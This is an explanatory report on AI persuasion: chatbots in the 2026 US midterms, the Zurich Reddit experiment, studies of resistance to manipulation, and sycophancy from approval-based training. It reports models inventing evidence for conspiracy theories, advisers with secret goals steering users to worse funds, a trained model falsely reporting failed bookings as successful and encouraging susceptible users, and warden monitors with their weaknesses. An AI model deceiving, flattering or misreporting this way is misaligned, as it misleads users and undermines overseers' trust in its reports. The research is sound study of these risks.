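A chatbot has the best chance to influence someone's politics when that person brings up the subject. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports how often people did this with its chatbot, Claude, in a sample of 250,000 American conversations from the last full week of September. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) adds figures for Election Day.

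| Share of US conversations with Claude | September 2026 | Election Day |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues, broadly defined | 5.75% | about 10% |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | more than 5% |
| Asking whom or what to vote for | 0.01% | not reported |

The last figure for September amounts to about 25 conversations in the whole sample. Political topics were also rare on the chatbot that Velez and colleagues built, where 0.74% of conversations during the experiment concerned the midterms, 0.3% immigration and 0.04% abortion. *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, Free Systems' analysis of conversations from April and May, found that about half a percent were about politics, roughly the same share as home furnishing. Only 3% of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

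Whether chatbots are less political than feeds depends on what counts as politics. Free Systems compares its figure of half a percent with the roughly 6% that Facebook executives used to give for political content in the feed. Anthropic's broad category, at 5.75%, is close to Facebook's figure. But people scroll past far more posts in a day than they have chatbot conversations, so equal percentages would still mean many more political messages from the feed.

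Shares of conversations also understate how many people are involved. At the September rate, someone who has 200 conversations a month would have about one on elections. But political conversations probably come disproportionately from people who already follow politics closely, and Velez and colleagues point out that these people's attitudes tend to be the hardest to change.

Less reassuringly, the share of conversations about elections rose about tenfold between late September and Election Day, so people were consulting the chatbot just before they voted, when any effect had little time to fade. Anthropic also found that people were much more likely to want help deciding in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Voters tend to know little about these, and the experiments suggest that opinions on unfamiliar questions are the easiest to change. Nobody has measured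 whether the chatbot's answers changed any votes.

Political campaigns are trying to influence what chatbots tell voters. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a liberal group that helps people stand for office, says candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them. His team has built a system to influence those answers. If this works, a candidate could affect voters' conversations with a chatbot without its maker intending it or the voters knowing. Velez and colleagues tested a hidden instruction but not biased sources, which they think might have larger effects.

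### Campaign chatbots that text voters

Some campaigns in the 2026 midterms used AI chatbots to start text conversations with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, who called himself "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots to text voters because he wanted them to feel that someone was listening.

According to the Republican strategist Eric Wilson in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, a human writes and sends the first text in almost all cases, and the AI takes over only if the voter replies. Its skill in conversation therefore does nothing to get the conversation started. The available figures suggest that few people reply:

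- In Wisconsin's Supreme Court election, a group supporting the eventual winner, Chris Taylor, hired the company Convos to text more than a million voters. This led to just over 10,000 conversations in less than three weeks, or about 1%, as Deseret News (2026) reported.
- Vector Political, a competitor, told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, which is also about 1%. It put the share of people who reply at all at 5% to 10%.
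- Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a campaign that told CBS News that 1.7% of the voters it targeted had responded. Of those, 10% to 20% stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

Most of these numbers come from companies promoting their own products, so they are unlikely to be too low. Suppose 1.7% of voters who are texted respond, and the chatbot moves each of them by 13 points on a 100-point scale, as AI did in the British experiments. The average shift among everyone texted is then 0.017 × 13, or about 0.2 points. This is probably still an overestimate, since few people who answer a campaign's text will spend 14 minutes on the conversation, as the paid participants did. The 10,000 conversations were too few to explain much of Taylor's large margin of victory.

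Response rates are low partly because the messages arrive by text. One Ohio voter told NPR that she gets up to five political texts a day and can't tell who sends them. Jessica Alter, who chairs a group that helps Democrats with digital campaigning, said AI is not at its best when used to rescue "channels that people already hate". Response rates could be higher in an app that people open willingly.

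The texts can be useful to campaigns even though few voters reply. Convos gives its clients detailed reports on the concerns of voters who write back, and several of the people interviewed valued the chatbots as much for listening as for persuading. A campaign could use these reports to choose better messages for its leaflets and speeches, which reach many more people than the chatbot. No one has published a randomised test of whether the texts changed opinions or votes.

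Campaigns spent much more on AI-generated advertisements. Tadepalli puts the total for the midterms at $187 million or more and says that campaigns themselves admitted the advertisements had not been very effective. In January, the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, released one in which his Republican rival, Senator John Cornyn, appeared to dance with a Democratic candidate. Two months later, Cornyn answered with an AI video of Paxton driving with his alleged mistresses, according to Deseret News.

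These advertisements provide little evidence about the ability that the conversation experiments measured, because a video can't respond to the viewer. AI probably made the videos cheaper and quicker to produce, but viewers still saw ordinary attack advertisements.

### What the midterm results can reveal about AI

Tadepalli argues that if AI had given campaigns superhuman persuasive power, the election results should have shown it. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI advertising, so they should have done better than the polls predicted if AI messages had been changing minds late in the campaign. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

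This argument has a gap, because nobody knows how Republicans would have done without AI. They fell four points short of their polls, but AI advertising could still have won them a point if they would otherwise have fallen five points short. The result is also consistent with AI having had no effect or having lost them a point.

Other factors were certainly involved. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that anger about AI data centres helped Democrats in important races. Polls can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to persuasion, such as reaching the wrong mix of people or misjudging who will vote. The advertisements had been running since January, so if they had changed minds by the summer, the autumn polls would already have picked up the change.

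A party with nine tenths of the spending would probably not have lost so badly if AI advertising could shift most voters by ten points. The experiments never suggested that advertisements had an effect that large. For the texting campaigns, they suggest an average shift of a few tenths of a point among the people contacted, which is too small to detect when the polling error is four points. The midterm results are therefore compatible both with AI persuasion having no effect and with it having the small effect one would predict from its tiny audience.

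Tadepalli's explanation of why the experiments may mislead is more convincing. Participants volunteer their attention for a long exchange and trust the AI by default, while a canvasser on a doorstep has neither advantage. Tadepalli also suspects that people who sign up for such studies don't hold their beliefs very strongly. But that can't explain the gap in the basic-income experiment, because Velez and colleagues drew the stealth and overt groups from the same volunteers. The overt conversation easily shifted participants' views, so the gap arose because the stealth group didn't have that conversation.

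### Covert influence operations

Governments that secretly try to influence other countries' politics have fewer scruples than election campaigns and don't need to please customers. AI should suit them well because it can write large numbers of posts in many languages. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, concludes that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of covert influence campaigns, but that it remains an open question whether these campaigns affect public opinion.

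Tadepalli thinks influence operations that use AI mostly fail. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. In the first report, none of the five operations scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying, and even a well-written post changes nothing if only other fake accounts read it.

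The evidence has two weaknesses. The first report dates from 2024, before the models that beat expert persuaders existed. OpenAI can also describe only the operations it caught, which may be the clumsier ones. An operation whose accounts attracted real followers by behaving like ordinary people would be harder to find, and one that ran an open model on its own computers would not appear in OpenAI's records.

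More recent fake accounts are no easier to judge. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found hundreds of them arguing that Nvidia should be allowed to sell its chips to China. Tadepalli doubts that a remark from an unknown account ever changed anyone's mind on export controls. That is plausible, but it is an impression. Such accounts may instead be meant to make a view look popular. A legislator who sees hundreds of similar posts might conclude that the public holds that view, even if the posts persuaded nobody.

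### The secret experiment on Reddit

The best evidence against the sceptics is the University of Zurich's secret experiment on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, where AI appeared to change minds more successfully than nearly all human users. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers' accounts posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in threads where they competed with human commenters for attention.

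A user whose view has changed, even slightly, marks the comment that changed it with a symbol called a delta. The researchers reported in a draft that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments normally did. In one version, a second model inferred each user's age, sex and politics from their earlier posts so that the comment could be tailored to them, but this worked hardly better than the version without that information. They also reported that users never said they suspected AI had written the comments.

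The experiment was also a serious breach of research ethics. The researchers used invented identities on people who had not agreed to take part, and they broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI content. The university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The researchers told the moderators only after collecting the data, and in their instructions to the model they falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. After the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, Reddit threatened legal action, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish, so other scientists never got to examine the full study in the usual way.

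Its results also need careful reading because a delta is one person's public statement that a comment changed their view, there was no control group, and some people may award deltas out of courtesy. The average human comment is a low standard, since many comments take only a moment to write.

More importantly, the forum requires posters to be open to changing their minds and to reply to people who argue with them. They had chosen the subject and asked for the argument, which removes the obstacle that stopped both the campaign texts and the chatbot in the basic-income experiment. Few people invite arguments about their politics, but many ask for advice about a purchase, an illness or an unfamiliar ballot measure. An AI with a hidden aim would already have the person's attention in those conversations.

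## How people resist manipulation, and where resistance fails

Once a chatbot has someone's attention, its influence depends on how that person judges what it writes. Epistemic vigilance is psychologists' term for the mental checks people use to judge whether a source and its message deserve belief. Dan Sperber and colleagues described these checks in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010). One of those colleagues, Hugo Mercier, argued in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than most of us assume.

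People check whether a claim fits what they already know, whether the speaker is competent to judge it, and what the speaker stands to gain. Suppose a stranger tells a resident that the new tram line will pay for itself in two years. The resident may remember that the last line lost money, wonder what the stranger knows about transport, and become more wary after learning that the stranger owns land beside the route.

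### Why listeners should be hard to fool

The case for vigilance starts from evolution. If speakers could easily mislead everyone, people who ignored them would have done better than people who believed them, and over many generations humans would have stopped listening. Speakers would then have had no reason to talk. Since people still learn most of what they know from others, listeners must have been able to filter out enough falsehoods to make listening worthwhile.

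This argument shows only that listening was worthwhile on average. People could still have made serious mistakes, and the argument concerns deception by other humans at the pace of human speech. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the time of GPT-3 that draws heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman, makes the narrower prediction that people will rarely change important actions after a short interaction with someone they don't trust. This doesn't cover long relationships, trusted advisers or opinions that people can change without consequences.

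Election campaigns are a good test of the prediction, because their messages are short and come from strangers with an obvious interest in the result. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 US field experiments on campaign contact, such as doorstep visits and phone calls. Their best estimate was that contact had no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Some campaigns changed minds when they contacted voters long before election day, but the effect faded. Alexander Coppock and colleagues tested advertisements from the 2016 presidential race in 59 experiments. The effects were small on average and varied little with who had paid for the advertisement or which party the viewer supported.

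These results fit the theory but don't prove it. Voters may have ignored the messages, or they may have known the candidates too well for one more message to matter.

Vigilance is also different from stubbornness. Someone who never changed their mind would gain nothing from listening, so vigilant people should still accept good arguments. The 13-point shifts after conversations with AI about British policy are therefore compatible with the theory if good reasons persuaded people. If bad reasons work just as well, that would be evidence against the theory.

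### Whether people check what an AI tells them

People can check a claim against what they know only if they know something about the subject. A chatbot often supplies details that are new to the listener, such as the cost of a tram line in another country, and these don't contradict anything they already know. This may be why participants in the *Science* experiments could barely tell how much of what they heard was false.

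Another way to test a claim is to argue against it, and people seem to do this less with an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some thought they were talking to an AI and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and always opposed the participant's first view. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more.

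In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a human. Many said that AI couldn't really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance. Tomaino concludes that people saw little point in trying to persuade it, and that not objecting made them more open to its position.

This may matter less when the AI has strong evidence. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues cite an experiment in which conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs by similar amounts whether people thought they were talking to an AI or to a human expert. Few people have much evidence about when to exercise, so the outcome of that discussion may depend more on how hard they defend their preference.

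Believing that AI is competent makes people easier to persuade, but it isn't essential. Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments on conspiracy beliefs and found that each extra point of trust in AI, on a seven-point scale, came with a further 2.1-point fall in belief. Among people with fairly low trust, belief still fell by about 10.7 points on a 100-point scale.

Labelling a chatbot as AI does not make people more careful either. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr tested such a label with 1,500 British adults. A persuasive chatbot moved people by 12.6 points without the label and by 13.1 points with it. The label added little information, because at least 98% of each group recognised that they had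 talked to an AI. Labels could be more useful in a feed, where it is harder to tell who or what wrote a post.

### When people suspect a motive

People resist much more when they learn what a chatbot is trying to do. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed another group the same label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim. This group's views moved by 6.3 points, about half as much as the others'. They argued back more and rated the chatbot as more manipulative, but they didn't end the conversation early.

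AI is also less persuasive to people who suspect it of political bias. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. One group first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed, and saw a picture of Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

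On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 0.86 among people who saw the message and by 1.20 among people who did not. The message therefore reduced persuasion by 28%. People who saw it wrote more and argued more, so they were resisting rather than losing interest.

The researchers had told ChatGPT to argue for the economists' consensus and to remain truthful, so resistance in this case left people further from the experts' view. Suspicion of a speaker's motives can protect people from manipulation, but it can also make them reject accurate corrections. A politician who wants voters to ignore an accurate chatbot can call it biased.

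Suspicion also doesn't protect people from a bias they don't know about. The University of Washington's *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views* describes an experiment in which Democrats and Republicans made political decisions with help from a standard, liberal or conservative version of ChatGPT. Supporters of both parties tended to lean towards the side of the biased version they had used. According to PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI*, the researchers created the bias with hidden instructions and didn't tell participants that it might exist. One of the two tasks also used obscure topics, on which few people had firm views.

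A campaigner's badge or a salesperson's commission is a clue to their motives. A chatbot can look exactly the same whoever wrote its instructions.

### Changing beliefs that seemed immovable

Conspiracy theories used to be a standard example of beliefs that evidence can't change. An influential explanation was that these beliefs meet psychological needs, so believers have reasons to keep them whatever the facts. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested this on 2,190 believers in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. In this experiment, mentioned earlier, belief fell by about 20% after a conversation with an AI, and the effect lasted two months.

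In June 2026, *Science* published an expression of concern about the paper, a formal notice that warns readers of possible problems. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the team had applied its rules for screening participants inconsistently, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The team told the journal that a corrected analysis gave results with the same direction and significance, and about the same size. The journal was still evaluating that analysis when it published the notice.

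Other experiments have produced the same result, so the finding doesn't depend on this dataset. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students reproduced it in two independent experiments. The original team also repeated the test with GPT-5.2 for *Just the Facts*. Belief fell by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 points after a conversation on an unrelated topic. Of the people who began on the "true" side of the scale, 23% ended on the "false" side.

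Several details suggest that these people were responding sensibly to evidence. The AI changed beliefs much less when it had to persuade without facts or reasoning. Its attempts to build rapport, tell stories or appeal to empathy were not associated with larger changes. A single written message had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation, so the AI didn't need to wear people down. Even among people whose friends and family mostly shared the belief, it fell by about 7 points more than in the control group.

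People can also lose confidence in a belief without hearing any new evidence. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* describes an experiment in which believers who only thought about their reservations lost about as much confidence as those who discussed their doubts with a chatbot. Reflection had a similar effect on ordinary beliefs, such as the idea that spicy food is good for the metabolism, so it seems to make people less sure in general rather than helping them pick out falsehoods.

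This probably explains only a small part of the effect Costello and colleagues found. Most of their participants had already explained their reasons before giving their first rating, and the control group's ratings barely changed afterwards. However, the reflection experiment did not reduce belief among the people most inclined to see conspiracies everywhere, who may be the ones who worry policymakers most.

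### When the AI argues for the conspiracy

If people could reliably tell good evidence from bad, it should be harder for an AI to promote a false theory than to refute it. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI fact-checker rated 91% of these theories false.

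In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without most of its safeguards raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points when it argued for it, and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference between these effects could be due to chance. Participants rated the arguments for the theory as slightly stronger and said they contained more new information. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had similar effects in both directions.

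In the fourth experiment, the researchers used newer models and let them invent evidence. The table shows the results when they told the models to promote the theory.

| Model | Share of its claims that were false | Average change in belief, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory. The other three models were very persuasive, although a large share of what they wrote was false. Grok's claims were false about twice as often as Claude's, yet the two models had nearly the same effect on participants. If participants had been good at spotting invented evidence, they would have reacted very differently to the two models.

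The best explanation for why resistance fails is that people respond fairly sensibly to the evidence they see but can't check during a conversation whether it is real. This is a reasonable way to form beliefs when most sources are honest, but it becomes a weakness when a source can invent evidence faster than anyone can look it up.

Stopping an AI from lying would reduce the problem but not remove it. In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate information. Its arguments for conspiracy theories then raised belief by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 points without this rule. The drop was partly because it sometimes ended up arguing against the theory. When it did promote the theory, it kept 64% of its usual effect, apparently by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

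The truth still had some advantages. In the first experiment, arguments against the theory moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while arguments for it moved only 7% that far. People were also reluctant to spread a theory they had just come to find more plausible. The share willing to post in its favour rose by no more than 9 percentage points after a conversation for it with any of the four newer models, compared with a fall of about 24 percentage points after a conversation against it. The posts were mock posts because the researchers did not want to spread conspiracy theories online.

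Corrections also worked in the first experiment, where belief fell to 5.8 points below its starting level after a second AI conversation exposed the false claims. But the correction came immediately, from researchers who knew which claims were false. Someone misled by a chatbot at home may never be corrected.

### Fraud, isolation and trusted intimates

A successful fraud has a false answer to each question a careful person would ask. Bernard Madoff's investment business, which collapsed in 2008, sent its clients statements showing profits that looked plausible because they were steady rather than spectacular. Madoff looked competent because he was a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange. Many clients invested on the advice of friends, who had no reason to lie and believed they were making money themselves.

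AI advisers with hidden aims can take advantage of people in a similar way. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, asked 120 people to make four decisions with an AI's help, such as which of three simulated funds to invest in. In half of the tasks, the AI had a secret goal, such as steering the person towards a worse fund with a high broker's fee. In those tasks, people chose the option the AI was promoting 65.4% of the time. Some of them might have made the same choice anyway, and the experiment had no group that decided without an AI, so this figure doesn't measure the AI's effect. The money was also simulated, so people may have been less careful than they would be with their savings.

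Isolation makes manipulation easier because it cuts people off from other sources they could check a claim against. For example, Jim Jones, the leader of a religious movement called the Peoples Temple, persuaded followers to move from the United States to Jonestown, a remote settlement in Guyana. More than 900 people died there in 1978, most of them from poison that Jones had ordered them to take. Many had no real choice, since armed guards were present and about a third of the dead were children. But Jones had persuaded people to leave their homes and relatives before he was able to force them.

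A chatbot can't cut people off so completely. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes a milder version, in which someone gets their news only from their assistant's summaries. They could still look elsewhere but might see no reason to.

Friends and partners can influence people because they have usually earned their trust. *Risks from AI persuasion* suggests that they probably affect opinions much more than political campaigns do, but notes that good data are hard to get. The research mentioned earlier on text messages between people who know each other also supports this. It is evidence that a friend or partner could mislead someone more easily than a stranger could, not that they usually do.

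An assistant could earn trust by being useful. People who find it was right about a train time or a computer problem might then rely on it for answers they can't check. *Risks from AI persuasion* points out that such a system wouldn't have to change anyone's mind permanently, as long as people came back to it before the effect wore off.

Greater use may not lead to greater trust. In the experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, people who used AI often were harder to persuade than other participants. They may have learned from its mistakes, or they may have differed from other people to begin with.

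### Warnings before the conversation

A short warning can make people somewhat more wary of a friendly chatbot they would otherwise not suspect. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested such a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking to an AI about politics, some participants read that language models can make honest mistakes but also "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate", and that models may emphasise one side of an issue.

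Orchinik and Rand's main estimate is that the warning reduced persuasion by 48%, with a margin of error from 37% to 60%. In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the AI would argue for, but this gave no detectable extra protection. Participants' general trust in AI did not fall significantly.

The warning may have reduced the shift in opinion by less than half. The average reduction was 2.1 points, a quarter of the average 8.4-point shift in the groups that didn't see the warning. The two calculations probably differ because they give different weight to topics on which people moved a lot and those on which they moved a little. A reduction of between a quarter and a half would also fit the results of the bias message and the disclosed instructions.

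It is less clear whether warnings make people more discerning or just harder to persuade. The bias message in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment made people less willing to accept the consensus among economists. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds did not detectably change how far their conspiracy beliefs fell. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect from the warning, but Costello and colleagues estimated at most a 3% chance that it more than halved the fall in belief. Perhaps people who expect persuasion still accept strong evidence about facts but become more cautious about political arguments. Nobody has tested the same warning with honest and dishonest chatbots discussing the same subject.

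In all these experiments, people saw the warning just before the conversation. Its effect might wear off with repetition, as the effect of cookie notices has for many people. But unlike disclosing a chatbot's real instructions, a general warning doesn't depend on the chatbot's owner being honest.

### A second AI that watches the conversation

Wachowiak and colleagues tested a defence that acts during the conversation. A second AI, which they call a warden, reads each exchange and can privately advise the user if it detects manipulation. It can't block the first AI's messages, and the user can ignore the advice. In the investment task, the warden might point out that the adviser keeps recommending the fund with the highest fee.

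The warden reduced how often people made the choice that the manipulative AI was steering them towards, from 65.4% of the time to 30.4%. The reduction was largest for the investment task (45 percentage points) and smallest for a hiring decision (19 points), where it could have been due to chance.

The warden was a less capable model than the AI it was watching. In simulations where other language models played the users, even wardens no more capable than those simulated users cut the manipulators' success rate from 34.7% to 13.5%. This suggests that spotting manipulation may be easier than carrying it out, but single language models predicted the human participants' behaviour poorly, and the manipulators had not been trained to get past a warden.

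False alarms are a more immediate problem. When the first AI was honest, the warden reduced the share of people who made the right decision by 8.6 percentage points. In the hiring task, for example, it sometimes mistook a fair discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for an attempt to steer the user.

Whether this harm is acceptable depends on how common manipulation is. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 conversations are manipulative. At the rates in the experiment, the warden would prevent about 3.5 bad decisions in those 10 conversations and cause about 85 in the other 990. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the warden does more good than harm only when at least one conversation in five is manipulative. The threshold may be lower, because some of the honest AI's "failures" were harmless, such as users sharing one file instead of a whole folder. Even so, a warden like this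 makes more sense for large investments or requests for passwords than for every conversation.

A warden is also another adviser the user has to trust. If the company that supplies the chatbot also supplies the warden, it could train both to overlook the same kind of influence.

People resist manipulation best when a stranger argues openly about a subject they know well, which is the situation most campaign experiments tested. They are much less protected when they ask a familiar assistant about an unfamiliar subject and have no reason to suspect a motive. Whether the answer informs or misleads them then depends mainly on the people who train and instruct the assistant.

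## Chatbots trained to please and to hold attention

Developers can unintentionally train a chatbot to mislead its users. They train chatbots partly on people's reactions, and people tend to react well to agreement, praise and warmth. Training that rewards good reactions can therefore produce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. The same training can also make a chatbot hard to stop using.

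### How approval turns into flattery

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his brother has chosen a friend as best man, and that he is thinking of skipping the wedding. A frank reply would say that his hurt is understandable, ask whether he has talked to his brother, and warn that he might regret staying away. A flattering reply would say that he deserves better and has every right not to go. The flattering reply makes him feel better, so he gives it a thumbs-up. The developer receives that rating within seconds, but will probably never learn if the brothers stop speaking.

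During post-training, the model writes many replies, a scoring system rates them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score usually combines several signals. Suppose a grader that checks whether advice is sound gives the frank reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while 50% of users approve of the frank reply and 70% of the flattering one. The result depends on how much weight the developer gives to users' approval:

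| Weight on user approval | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74 | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.62 |
| 60% | 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62 | 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.66 |

With these invented numbers, the flattering answer scores higher when approval counts for more than half of the score. The training changes the model's general behaviour, so the next person who complains about a sister or a boss also gets a more agreeable answer. If users of the new version return more often in a trial, the company has a reason to keep it, even if nobody asked for flattery.

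Feeds learn from reactions too, but only a chatbot writes its own replies. A chatbot with memory can also bring up the slight weeks later, when the man mentions his family. *MERIT* (2026) describes a persuasion agent that uses memory much more deliberately. Over years of conversations with the same person, the agent records how trusting and receptive they are, which strategies have worked on them and how they negotiate.

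In one respect, feeds adapt to individuals more directly than chatbots do. A feed predicts what each user will click on, whereas chatbot developers usually pool everyone's ratings to train one model, so the man's thumbs-up barely affects his own next conversation. But that model can still learn to treat different kinds of people differently.

### Learning to pick out susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when a model is trained on users' approval. They started with a small, safety-trained model, Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, and had other language models play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on the simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

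Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Admitting the error earned poor ratings, so the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In another, users tempted by drugs or violence approved of replies that supported them, and the model learned to encourage them.

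Most real people would probably not reward such advice, so the researchers ran versions of the second setting in which only a small share of users did. Even when that share was 2%, the model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This earned the most approval overall because each group got the replies it liked.

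Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the problem in the model trained with 2% susceptible users. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the model's test scores but reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. Using another AI to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

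The experiment shows that training can teach a chatbot to find and exploit a susceptible minority if one exists, but not how many real users would reward harmful advice, because Williams and colleagues decided how the simulated users would react. The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long. Attempts to train on longer ones were too unstable to make the behaviour noticeably worse.

### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

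A milder version of the problem reached real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

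OpenAI's checks before release failed to catch the update's sycophancy. The company had tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. A trial that measures whether people like a model can't detect flattery, because flattery is one of the reasons people like it.

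This account comes from the company, which called it an early assessment. The update combined several changes, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy the ratings alone caused. The episode came to light because the flattery was obvious, and a model that was only slightly more agreeable might have passed the same trial and stayed in use.

### What flattery does to people's judgement

Sycophancy was common in chatbots well beyond that one update. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. Other users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The models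 included GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, so the exact rates may not apply to the chatbots of late 2026.

In one of their experiments, 800 Americans discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Compared with the second group, people who got endorsement:

- felt 25% more strongly that they were in the right
- were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship
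- were 13% more likely to say they would use the AI again for similar questions.

Participants often described the flattering AI as objective or fair. This helps explain why the defences in the previous section offer little protection. People become wary when they suspect that someone wants to change their mind, and flattering responses give them little reason to suspect this because they affirm what people already believe.

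Cheng and colleagues' comparison probably exaggerates the effect of flattery, because the other AI criticised people rather than staying neutral. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one in an experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to the sycophantic AI didn't blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who had talked to the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so both results could be right.

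Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Some discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, while others used no AI. By the end, those who used the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), but the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

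In another experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of AI without labels and chose one to continue with. More than half (54.6%) chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the third expected by chance, so a company that gave people the style they picked would give most of them a sycophantic AI. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging AI more often mentioned objective advice.

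### Wanting more while enjoying it less

Flattery affects what people think of themselves. Warmth can affect how attached they become to the chatbot. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this by assigning 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute ran the experiment.

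The researchers used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that they could add to the model's internal activity or subtract from it. Adding it made the AI joke more, claim to have feelings and show interest in building a relationship, while subtracting it made the AI cold and formal. The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones, in points on 100-point scales in every row except the last.

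| Measure | Difference with a warm AI |
|---|---|
| How engaging it was in the first conversation | +11 |
| How engaging it was in the twentieth conversation | +4 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |

The warm AI became less enjoyable, while people's wish for AI company grew. Kirk and colleagues compare this with the early stages of dependence, when people keep wanting something that gives them less and less pleasure. Sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month in every group, and faster with the warm AI. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may partly reflect ordinary reluctance to end a routine.

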